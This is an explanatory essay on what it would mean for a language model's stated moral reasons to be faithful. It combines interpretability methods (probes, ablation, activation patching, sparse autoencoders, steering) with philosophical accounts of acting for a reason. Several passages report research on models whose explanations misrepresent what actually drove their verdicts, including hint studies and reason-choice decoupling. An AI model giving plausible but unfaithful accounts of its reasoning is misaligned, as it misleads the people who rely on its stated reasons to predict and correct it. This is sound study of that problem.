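# What a faithful moral reason would mean in mechanistic terms

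## Stated reasons, verdicts and what "faithful" asks

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text a person gives it. When people ask such a model a moral question, the answer usually includes a judgement about what someone should do and a reason for that judgement. Researchers who study faithfulness ask whether the stated reason accurately reflects the process that produced the judgement. This question belongs partly to machine learning, where researchers have built tools for examining a model's internal calculations, and partly to philosophy, where people have long disputed what it is to act for a reason.

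Suppose a patient with epilepsy could have a seizure at work that hurts colleagues, but refuses to let the employer know. Someone asks a model whether the patient's doctor may tell the employer anyway. The model answers "do not tell" and gives confidentiality as the reason. "Do not tell" is the verdict, the moral judgement or choice. Confidentiality is the stated reason, the consideration on which the verdict rests, according to the answer. A consideration is anything that counts for or against a verdict, whether or not the answer mentions it, so the danger to colleagues is a consideration too. Each consideration has a weight, which is how strongly it pushes the verdict one way or the other.

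Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence similarly. A competent judge picks out the morally relevant features of a situation, weights them, attaches reasons to them, combines them into a judgement, and notices when information is missing. On this account, a stated reason is a claim about how the judge weighed the features, and that claim can be false.

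### Faithful, plausible, morally good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) An explanation can have either property without the other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each case. A printout of every number inside a model would be a perfectly faithful explanation of its output, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it. If researchers instead asked readers how they would have decided, then gave them their own answers as the explanation of the model, the readers would find it very convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

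The second sort of failure is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also conclude that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by judging it themselves. A reader who could tell whether the explanation matched the process would already understand the process and wouldn't need the explanation.

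A reason's faithfulness is also separate from its moral goodness. Suppose the verdict in the epilepsy case came from a crude habit learned in training, where any question containing "doctor" and "employer" tends to end in a refusal. The stated reason, confidentiality, would then be plausible and morally respectable but unfaithful. Now suppose the answer read "do not tell, because the employer dislikes paperwork", and the employer's dislike of paperwork really had caused the verdict. That reason would be faithful but bad. Finding that a reason is faithful therefore doesn't show that the reason or the verdict is good, but it does identify which reason people should argue with.

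### Why the question arises

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of models, drawn from searches that ended in July 2025. Researchers asked models to justify their verdicts in 33 of the papers (48%), but they didn't investigate in any of them whether the justifications "genuinely grounded their verdicts". Snoswell and colleagues think a justification has value only if it expresses considerations that the model would treat as equally binding in similar cases, and this seems right. Someone who reads "because of confidentiality" will expect the same model to protect the next patient's confidentiality too. That expectation is unfounded if confidentiality didn't influence the first verdict.

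A 2026 *Nature* article by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities sets out a roadmap for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the article separates moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Tests that check only whether outputs are acceptable face what the article calls the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes this as the possibility that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from the reproduction of patterns in the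 training text.

Those two descriptions are not quite equivalent. A model could reproduce a pattern from its training with complete stability. If the pattern is "where there is a medical confidence, do not tell", and the presence of a confidence triggered it, then confidentiality contributed to the verdict, however the model acquired the pattern. Faithfulness is therefore only part of an answer to the facsimile problem. Competence in the roadmap's sense requires a reason that is both morally relevant and operative, and faithfulness concerns whether the reason is operative.

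The roadmap's remedy, according to UAB Reporter, is to write questions that are not in models' training data and then vary their details. Some changes should matter morally (a lie to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party) and others should not (a lie is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday). Libert and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine models. They wrote five versions of each of three scenarios, changing the wording but keeping every number and morally relevant feature fixed. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing, under instructions to wait for legal review before it intervenes. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate of one verdict by 99 percentage points. The moral considerations were the same in every version, so they cannot explain that difference.

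Two other studies compare the reasons models give with the choices they make. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted the more than 600 responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At Stages 1 and 2 people argue from punishment and self-interest, at Stages 3 and 4 from social expectations and rules, and at Stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles. About 86% of the models' responses fell in Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% of human responses. About half of human responses fall in Stage 4.

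Kasat and colleagues then compared the stage of each argument with the choice that went with it. Overall, the two were fairly strongly associated (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). In some models, though, they found arguments at Stage 5 or 6 paired with choices that fit Stage 3 or 4, which they call moral decoupling. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large models trained specifically to reason at length.

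This result is weaker evidence than the label "decoupling" suggests. To measure decoupling, a study must assign a stage to the choice as well as to the argument, and in part of their analysis Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice. But a person can consistently argue from universal rights for keeping a rule. A doctor who keeps a patient's secret out of respect for the patient's autonomy follows a rule and gives a Stage 5 reason for it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the coding scheme. Kasat and colleagues also raise a separate worry, that the highest stages closely resemble what developers reward in training, so high scores might reflect little more than a shared vocabulary.

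Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, prompted models either to reason first and then decide, or to decide first and then give their reasoning. They wrote 640 short scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups of people. A second model sorted the reasons into the 16 types of a scheme called MoralLens. Half of the types are consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and half are deontological, appealing to duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally.

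The measure was the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. Averaged over all models, it was 0.052 when the reasoning came before the decision and 0.230 when it came after. This means that about 53% of the reasons appealed to outcomes in the first condition and about 62% in the second. The reasoning that came before the decision was therefore split nearly evenly, although Samway and colleagues summarise it as favouring duties. The models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, scoring 0.792 on a measure of this, compared with 0.641 when they decided first.

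So the models that decided first talked more about outcomes and saved fewer people. These results are compatible because the scheme also counts a person's future contribution to society as an outcome, which one can use to defend saving one doctor over five criminals. More importantly, the two sets of reasons came from separate prompts and accompanied different decisions, so they don't show a model explaining a single decision in two ways. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model which decides first falls back on associations from training and then builds a justification. As some support for this, they found that reasons given before a decision tracked the models' choices more closely than reasons given afterwards, though they write that they "cannot establish causality".

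That limitation is built into the method. An answer might argue at length from the patient's dignity, then pick the option that dignity seems to count against. Dignity may have influenced the calculation in the expected direction but been outweighed by a consideration the answer left out. Or it may have had no effect on the choice, and the wording of the dilemma may have separately produced the moral prose and the verdict. The printed answer is the same in both cases. Agreement between reason and choice is no more decisive. An association of 0.61 could arise because the reasons drove the choices or because the dilemma drove both. Lyu and colleagues make the general point with sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered lists from the same inputs by different steps, so anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which algorithm is running.

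In 2023, as Kasat and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts and showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent what drove its answer. This line of research did not begin with moral questions. Such a mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong with the stated reason, but researchers have to examine the model's internals to learn which internal cause produced the answer. Kasat and colleagues say the same about testing their own hypothesis.

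### What a network computes, and three ways to examine it

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The program splits the text into words and pieces of words and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed values, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (for instance, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and passes the results on. At certain points the numbers for one word also mix with those for earlier words, which can link "refuses" to "the patient". The last layer gives a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

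A network's parameters stay the same from one question to the next. Engineers also call them "weights", but that word already has a moral use here. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. If confidentiality played a part in a verdict, it did so through the activations. Researchers often look for a feature, which is a direction or subspace in the activations that they take to represent one concept. Finding a feature for something like confidentiality is a separate problem.

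The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many texts, some of which involve a medical confidence and some of which do not, and fits a rule that tells the two kinds apart. The rule multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results:

p = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ + b

where the a's are the activations, and the researcher chooses the c's and the constant b so that p comes out above 0 for the texts with a confidence and below 0 for the others. If the rule also works on new texts, the activations carry information about confidences. It doesn't follow that the network uses the information. Lyu and colleagues put it as a slogan, that "what is known" does not imply "what is used", and they cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words although neither had any bearing on the task. A successful probe for confidentiality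 is compatible with confidentiality having sat idle while something else settled the verdict.

To find out whether a model uses a part, a researcher has to intervene on it. Ablation removes the part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with a value from another input. The researcher then runs the rest of the calculation and compares the outputs. If the score for "do not tell" was y before the replacement and y′ after it, the part's effect is y − y′. The choice of replacement matters a good deal because the part may never take the value zero in ordinary use, and a large effect might then show only that the later layers received an unusual input. Lyu and colleagues raise the same problem about deleting words from a model's input, since a garbled sentence can by itself lower the model's confidence.

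Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a researcher has two versions of the epilepsy question, identical except that the patient refuses in one and agrees in the other. She runs the model on both and stores the activations. Then she runs the "refuses" version again, replacing the activation at one chosen point with the stored one from the "agrees" version. If the output shifts towards "tell", that point carries something about the patient's wishes on which the verdict depends. If the output doesn't change, either the point doesn't carry that information or another part of the network compensates for the change. Some ablations also replace an activation with one from another input. The operation can be the same as in patching, but the aim of ablation is to remove information rather than to bring it in.

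### Degrees of faithfulness, and a case to measure

Ablation and patching produce quantities, which are hard to reduce to a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful". Jacovi and Goldberg had argued for dropping this binary on other grounds. An explanation approximates the process it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore always find one, but will learn very little from it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, down to a single decision. The aim would be to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

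How faithful a moral reason must be therefore depends on its use. A patient who wants to know roughly why a model advised silence can tolerate more distortion than a hospital that wants to predict the model's advice to the next thousand patients. But a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would misrepresent the model every time.

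But a degree of faithfulness has to measure something, and "how much did the reason contribute to the verdict?" can mean several different things. The epilepsy case is simple enough to show this if we assign numbers to its considerations. The numbers are invented and aren't meant to support any conclusion about medical ethics.

| Consideration | Pushes towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | do not tell | 3 |
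| The patient's refusal | do not tell | 2 |
| Damage to trust in doctors | do not tell | 2 |
| Risk to colleagues | tell | 3 |

The score is the sum of the weights against telling minus the weight for telling:

score = (3 + 2 + 2) − 3 = 4

The verdict is "do not tell" if and only if the score is above 0. The stated reason is confidentiality. In a real network, nobody has such a table, and the considerations may not combine by addition. In this example we can see the whole process, so any disagreement about whether confidentiality is a faithful reason must come from the meaning of "faithful" and not from missing facts about the model.

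There are four criteria that a check on the reason might apply:

- Necessity: without confidentiality, the verdict would have been different.
- Sufficiency: with confidentiality in place, and given a stated background, the verdict follows.
- Attribution share: confidentiality accounts for a large fraction of the verdict, or of the score behind it.
- Presence on the active pathway: confidentiality was part of the chain of internal steps that actually produced this verdict on this occasion.

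Each is a reasonable reading of the claim that the doctor should keep quiet "because of confidentiality", but they lead to different conclusions in this case.

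## What it is to judge or act for a reason

Philosophers have long disagreed about that "because", nearly always with human beings in mind. Their disagreements bear on models because a mechanistic criterion needs a target, and the natural one is the relation between a judge and the reason for which the judge reached a verdict.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with an imaginary Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason, but it doesn't justify the tax. In the epilepsy case,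 confidentiality counts in favour of silence regardless of what any model computes. An answer that gives confidentiality as the reason for the verdict also includes a claim about what moved the judge, and only that claim can be unfaithful.

A reason can also explain an action without being either of these. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Interpretability tools examine internal states, which are something like Othello's belief. A stated reason is usually about the world, such as the fact that a patient spoke to the doctor in confidence. So a researcher has to work out what an activation represents before she can say which consideration influenced the model.

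### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), made the causal account of reasons standard. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time denied that a person's reasons could cause her actions. They held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it. For example, when we see a driver raise his arm and learn that he is signalling a turn, we understand what he is doing. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions, but thought this account of explanation was incomplete.

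Davidson defined a primary reason as a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that the action is of that kind. A pro attitude is any want, value or sense of duty that inclines a person towards such actions. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise only because his doctor is watching. He has the reason and performs the action that it supports, but it isn't why he acts. Davidson proposed that a primary reason explains an action only if it causes the action. His argument is partly that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative, so finding one would weaken it.

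Another of Davidson's examples comes close to the problem of faithfulness. A woman who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. He points out that she may be wrong about which motive made her do it, particularly when one pleases her and the other does not. Both motives support the act, so the act itself doesn't show which she acted on.

One objection was that causes require laws, and no law predicts what people will do when, for instance, someone threatens them. Davidson replied that a causal claim implies that some law covers the two events, but not that anyone can state the law or that the law uses the same words as the claim. If a hurricane causes a catastrophe, the laws that would precisely predict the damage do not mention hurricanes or catastrophes. The laws that connect reasons with actions might likewise be neurological or physical. In a network, confidentiality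 could cause a verdict even if every exact regularity concerned activations rather than confidentiality.

Of the four criteria, presence on the active pathway comes closest to Davidson's requirement, since both concern what produced this act on this occasion. Necessity doesn't match that requirement. In a 1973 essay, Davidson considers a person who chooses to do something that other forces would have caused him to do anyway. Davidson holds that the choice still had a role, because whether the person acted intentionally depended on it. Similarly, confidentiality may be the reason a doctor stayed silent, even if she would have stayed silent for the sake of public trust in medicine had confidentiality never crossed her mind.

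Attribution share fits no better. Davidson distinguishes the causally strongest reason from the reason the agent thinks provides the best grounds, because weak-willed people act against their own best judgement. A large share would pick out the causally strongest reason, but a sincere person asked for her reasons might well give the one she thinks best.

### A cause that works in the wrong way

Davidson did not think that causation was enough. In an example he takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of causes must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning, and this man's plan did not include a stampede.

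Davidson's own example is harder because everything goes wrong inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and want unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and didn't do it intentionally. It doesn't help to require that the belief and want first produce a further want, to loosen his hold. They could produce that want in the wrong way, or it could open his hand in the wrong way. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions.

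The climber's belief and want meet all four criteria. Without them he would have kept hold, and given the state of his nerves, they were enough to make him let go. They account for most of the result, and they were part of the chain of internal events that led to it. But they were not the reason for which he let go, because he did not let go for a reason. So a purely causal test, however well a researcher carries it out, can show that a consideration had an effect without showing that anyone judged or acted on it.

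Brewer points out that the climber's belief and want do give him a reason to let go, but the fact that they do so is causally irrelevant. Suppose he could free himself only by pulling a pin on his harness. The thought of pulling it might unnerve him just as much, and his hand would still open, even though he would then have a reason to pull the pin instead.

This suggests a further test for models. A network's representation of a medical confidence might set off a general caution about sensitive subjects, which might favour any answer that begins "do not". Confidentiality would then cause the verdict much as the climber's thoughts caused his fumble. A researcher could rewrite the case so that the patient asks the doctor, in confidence, to tell the employer and nobody else. Respecting the confidence now requires the doctor to speak. If the same representation pushes towards "tell", its effect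 at least matches what the consideration supports. If it still pushes towards silence, general caution probably produced the original verdict too. None of the four criteria, applied to the original case alone, would reveal the difference. The test would catch the crudest cases, though it isn't a full answer to Davidson, who doubted that anyone could give one.

### The reason for which someone holds a belief

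A verdict is a judgement rather than a bodily movement, so theories about belief may suit it better than theories about action. Epistemologists use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* divides the main accounts into causal, counterfactual and doxastic (concerning belief) ones, and mixtures of these.

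On a causal account, the reason must produce or sustain the belief. Deviant causal chains are a problem here too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but isn't his evidence for it.

Kevin McCain's solution resembles a plan for an ablation experiment. He requires each reason to be an actual cause of the belief (a notion with several competing formal definitions) and a direct one, so that changing the reason would change the belief even with other relevant events set aside. He also requires that the reasons together would still be enough for the belief if every other direct cause were switched off. This combines presence on the active pathway with sufficiency, and it handles the Sylvia case because only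 the pain directly causes the belief about the leg. An odd consequence is that if Sally infers a second belief from a first, and then a third from the second, the third does not rest on the first. Similarly, in a network where each layer worked only on the output of the layer before, nothing in the middle could count as a basis for the verdict, however much the verdict depended on it. McCain says that we can still call Sally's last belief dependent on her first, and that dependence seems to be what we wanted to know about when assessing stated reasons.

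In 1971 Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection to causal accounts, using a reason that seems to support a belief without causing it. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards say so. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognises shows the same thing. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the reasoning could never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thinks that the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge, and therefore that his belief rests on it. Alvin Goldman disagrees, arguing that the lawyer does not know that his client is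 innocent of the eighth murder if he believes it solely because of the cards.

The line of reasoning fails all four criteria. The lawyer would still hold the belief without it, because of the cards. Without the cards, the lawyer's wish would keep the reasoning from convincing him. The reasoning therefore contributes nothing to the belief and was not part of the process that produced it.

Marshall Swain tried to save the causal approach by widening it. He accepted that a belief can be based on two reasons at once when both operate and either would be enough, just as a table can stand on four corner legs and a central one. He then added what he called pseudo-overdetermination. A reason pseudo-overdetermines a belief if it does not cause the belief, but would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the reason and the belief had still been present. The lawyer's reasoning qualifies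 because of the last condition. If he had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, he could not have had the overpowering wish either, and without that wish the reasoning would have caused the belief.

Swain's account comes closest to sufficiency, but only against a background without the main obstacle. Swain also stipulates that the verdict survives, which ablation leaves open, and asks what would then have caused it.

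Joseph Tolliver showed that this stipulation can reverse the direction of support. A student measures the length of a pendulum and works out its period, the time it takes to swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But if she had lacked her reason for the belief about the length and still held both beliefs, the belief about the period would have caused the belief about the length. Swain's definition therefore wrongly counts the period as a reason for which she holds her belief about the length. One could reply that she would have to make a new inference in that case, and that the definition should rule out such changes.

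On Tolliver's own doxastic account, a belief rests on a reason if, roughly, the person believes that the reason is evidence for it. The account adds a condition about how the reason would raise her confidence, to ensure that the reason supports the belief and not the other way round. The lawyer believes for a reason on this account because he accepts the line of reasoning. Critics object that small children seem to believe things for reasons although they have no concept of evidence. They also describe a cult member, Ezekiel, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be strange to conclude that all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God.

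None of the four criteria corresponds to a doxastic account. Suppose a model answers "because of confidentiality" and has something like a belief that confidentiality supports silence. On a doxastic account, that belief would be nearly enough to make confidentiality the model's reason, even if a crude habit had produced the verdict. This may be a tenable view of what justifies a belief, but faithfulness depends on how the verdict was actually produced. If the lawyer tells the court that he came to believe in his client's innocence by studying the evidence, he misreports how he formed the belief, even though the evidence supports it. His stated reason would therefore be unfaithful even if Lehrer is right about his knowledge.

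Some later accounts combine the two ideas. Ru Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* argues that the reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person takes it to support the belief. This adds what Brewer found missing in the climber. John Turri instead requires that the reason cause the belief through one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Blake-Turner notes that causal theorists of action have also turned to dispositions of this sort. Turri's account is easier to apply to a network, because a researcher could look for a stable tendency to respond to medical confidences with silence. Ye's would require her to find something inside the model that represents confidentiality as favouring silence.

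### Two motives for one right act

Moral philosophers met the problem of several sufficient causes in Immanuel Kant's account of moral worth, the credit that an action reflects on the person who does it. Kant describes a shopkeeper who gives honest change only to protect his reputation. His action is right but has no moral worth, because he does not do it from duty. The problem arises when someone acts from duty and inclination together. *Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons, 1989) begins with Friedrich Schiller's joke about a man who enjoys helping his friends and worries that this makes him unvirtuous. He is told to learn to despise them and then help them with aversion.

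Henson (1979), in *What Kant might have said*, answers by distinguishing two notions of moral worth. The first requires that no inclination support the dutiful act. The second requires only that the motive of duty be present and strong enough to have produced the act by itself, even if other motives also favored it. This second notion almost exactly matches the fourfold list's definition of sufficiency.

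Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that the sufficiency of duty may be an accident of circumstance. Invented numbers make the point clearer. A doctor's sense of duty pushes her towards keeping a secret with a weight of 3. Her fear of a lawsuit pushes the same way with a weight of 2, and her friendship with the employer pushes towards telling with a weight of 2. Duty alone would have been enough:

3 − 2 = 1

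Now suppose that the law changes, so that silence is what might get her sued. Her fear changes sides:

3 − 2 − 2 = −1

She tells, though her sense of duty is as strong as before. It was sufficient in the first case only because her fear happened not to oppose it. Similarly, a model's representation of confidentiality could be enough to keep it silent on one prompt but not on the next. Requiring duty to be sufficient in every possible situation would be too strict, since hardly anyone would pass. Herman instead asks which motive the person acted on. According to Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Herman holds that an action has moral worth if duty is its primary motive. Other motives may be present so long as the person does not act on them.

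Herman's "primary" motive is the one a person acts on, as distinct from one she merely has, rather than the motive with the largest share. Her view is closest to the criterion of presence on the active pathway, but she adds a requirement that is in none of the four criteria. The motive must be an interest in the action's being right, so that the person doesn't do the right thing by luck. Ferguson reports Noa Latham's objection that we cannot make sense of a person who has several motives and is moved by only one of them. If Latham is right, the objection also counts against Davidson's case, in which the poisoner was supposed to have two motives for killing Charles and perhaps to act on one. I find nothing incoherent in that, because a person can want two things and be thinking of only one of them when she acts. But where both motives contribute, there may be no single motive on which she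 acted.

Some readers of Kant went further than Henson. *About the Groundwork* describes a proposal that even acting on an inclination could have moral worth, so long as duty would have been enough without the inclination. Duty would then be an unused backup, much like the lawyer's line of reasoning on Swain's account. Having that backup may be to a person's credit, but "she did it from duty" would be a false report of what moved her. A sufficiency test therefore can't distinguish a motive that produced the action from one that was only a backup.

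Julia Markovits drops the requirement of a motive of duty. On her view, an action has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Helping a friend because the friend needs help can therefore have moral worth even if the helper never thinks of duty. Her example of a burning house, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows that "for the reasons" needs careful interpretation. A man runs into the house because he can help a trapped child escape, but he cares about this only because he expects praise and a reward. He is moved by the same fact that makes the rescue right, yet he does not respond to it as a moral reason.

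The fact that a child was trapped would pass a test of presence on the active pathway, and probably a test of necessity too, since the man would have stayed outside an empty house. "I went in because a child was trapped" is true, but it leaves out why that mattered to him. Similarly, confidentiality might affect a model's verdict only through a representation of what users like to read. A researcher who showed only that confidentiality affects the verdict would miss this, so she would also need to trace how it does. Even then, Markovits's condition is partly about ethics, and no measurement inside a model can establish that confidentiality is what makes silence right.

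### Whether reasons are causes at all

Jonathan Dancy rejects the assumption behind most of these proposals, that a reason explains an action by causing it. He argues that because people can act for good reasons, a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of an action. The patient's having spoken in confidence can count in favour of silence, but a doctor's belief that the patient did so usually cannot. A belief can sometimes be a reason, as when a man convinced that the security services are pursuing him takes that conviction as a reason to see a doctor. But Othello, as he deliberates, thinks about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs. Alvarez also argues that practical reasons are facts and not mental states, although she and Dancy disagree about cases like Othello's. Dancy allows that a falsehood can be someone's reason, so Othello's reason can be that Desdemona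 was unfaithful, even though she never was and her infidelity therefore cannot have caused his action.

If this is right, a researcher who searches a network for the model's reason won't find it there, because the reason is something about the patient. She may find states that a system needs in order to respond to reasons. But explaining the verdict by a reason means showing what counted in favour of it from the judge's point of view, and an ablation experiment doesn't show that.

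A causalist can concede that the doctor's reason is what she believes and not her believing it, but the question about Charles remains. The poisoner took both his pain and his being in the way to favour the poison. If she acted on only one of them, something beyond what she took to favour the act must make that true. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers the non-causalist an answer. To explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, the causalist also has to say that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, and a non-causalist can say this too.

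That weakens Davidson's claim to have the only explanation, but it doesn't make experiments on models pointless. Two models could give the same verdict and the same reason even though different considerations produced the verdict. To find out which consideration had more influence in each model, a researcher would have to change the case or the activations and see whether the verdict changed. On Dancy's view, she would have learned whether the model's representation of the confidence made a difference, not that an activation was the reason.

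His view does leave her with a harder problem. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he sees nothing good about doing so. Seeing the radio causes him to turn it on, but he doesn't seem to act for a reason. A network might move from "the patient spoke in confidence" to "do not tell" in the same way. Confidentiality would have produced the verdict, which is enough for the stated reason to be faithful. But none of the four criteria settles whether the model judged for that reason, as a person might.

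## Finding a moral reason inside a model whose values are spread across many units

A researcher who sets the philosophical worry aside and asks only whether confidentiality produced the verdict still has a practical problem. The reason "it would break confidentiality" is stated in words, but ablation and patching work on numbers inside the model. Before she can apply any of the four criteria, she has to identify which of those numbers represent confidentiality, so that she can remove, restore or measure it.

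Networks rarely have one unit (one position in a layer's list of activations, also called a neuron) that is high when a case involves a medical confidence and low otherwise, though such a unit would make the reason easiest to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles. Researchers can read every number in a network exactly, but they have to posit the variables that matter in its calculation, and these are generally not single units.

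### Why one unit seldom carries one value

Most concepts in a network have a distributed representation, meaning that a pattern over many units represents each concept, and each of those units also helps represent others. One explanation is superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has units, and it can do so by giving each concept its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts. As Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, an earlier team broke down the activity of a 512-unit layer into more than 4,000 features.

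A tiny invented network shows how it works. It has two units and has to represent three concepts.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 1 | 0 |
| Risk to others | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Loyalty | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If a text involves only confidentiality, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading for confidentiality is 1 and the readings for the other two concepts are −0.5. If the layer sets negative numbers to zero, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But the epilepsy case involves both confidentiality and risk, so the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Because the two concepts share units, the reading for each is then only about 0.5 instead of 1.

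It also has a cost for anyone who wants to remove a concept. Suppose that only risk is present and the researcher sets unit 1 to zero, in order to remove confidentiality. The reading for risk falls from 1 to about 0.75. She did not pick the wrong target, since unit 1 is the confidentiality direction in this network. The two directions overlap, so she cannot remove one and leave the other whole. In general, if two directions of length 1 have an overlap of c (the cosine of the angle between them), removing the first from an activation that contains only the second leaves

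reading for the second = 1 − c²

The second concept loses 1% of its strength if the overlap is 0.1 and 81% if it is 0.9. Real layers have thousands of units, so they have room for many directions that barely overlap, but the directions for two related moral concepts may not be among them.

### Three ways to locate confidentiality

The cheapest method is a contrast. The researcher collects cases that involve a medical confidence and similar cases that do not, runs the model on all of them, and subtracts one average from the other at a chosen layer:

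v = (mean activation with a confidence) − (mean activation without one)

She then scales v to length 1. For a new activation h, the dot product v·h measures how strongly the confidentiality direction is present. She can ablate the direction by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, or strengthen it by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets how much of v to add. Researchers call the second operation steering.

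The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the cases with a confidence are longer or sadder, v will partly be a direction for length or sadness. v also depends on the comparison set. Subtracting cases in which a doctor repeats hospital gossip gives a different vector from subtracting cases in which the patient has waived secrecy, though both might be labeled "confidentiality".

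A sparse autoencoder doesn't require her to name the concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

The d's are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards an accurate sum while keeping nearly all the f's at zero for any one activation. One such dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 directions and uses 64 at a time. The researcher looks for a direction that is strong in texts about medical confidences and ablates it by subtracting its term from the sum. But the sum only approximates h, and some of what the model encodes about confidentiality may lie in the remainder, which this ablation doesn't change.

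The third method begins with a hypothesis about the whole calculation. Researchers in causal abstraction, including Atticus Geiger and colleagues, write a simple algorithm and check whether parts of the network play the roles of its variables. The table of weights for the epilepsy case is such an algorithm. Its variable for confidentiality contributes 3 when there is a confidence and 0 otherwise.

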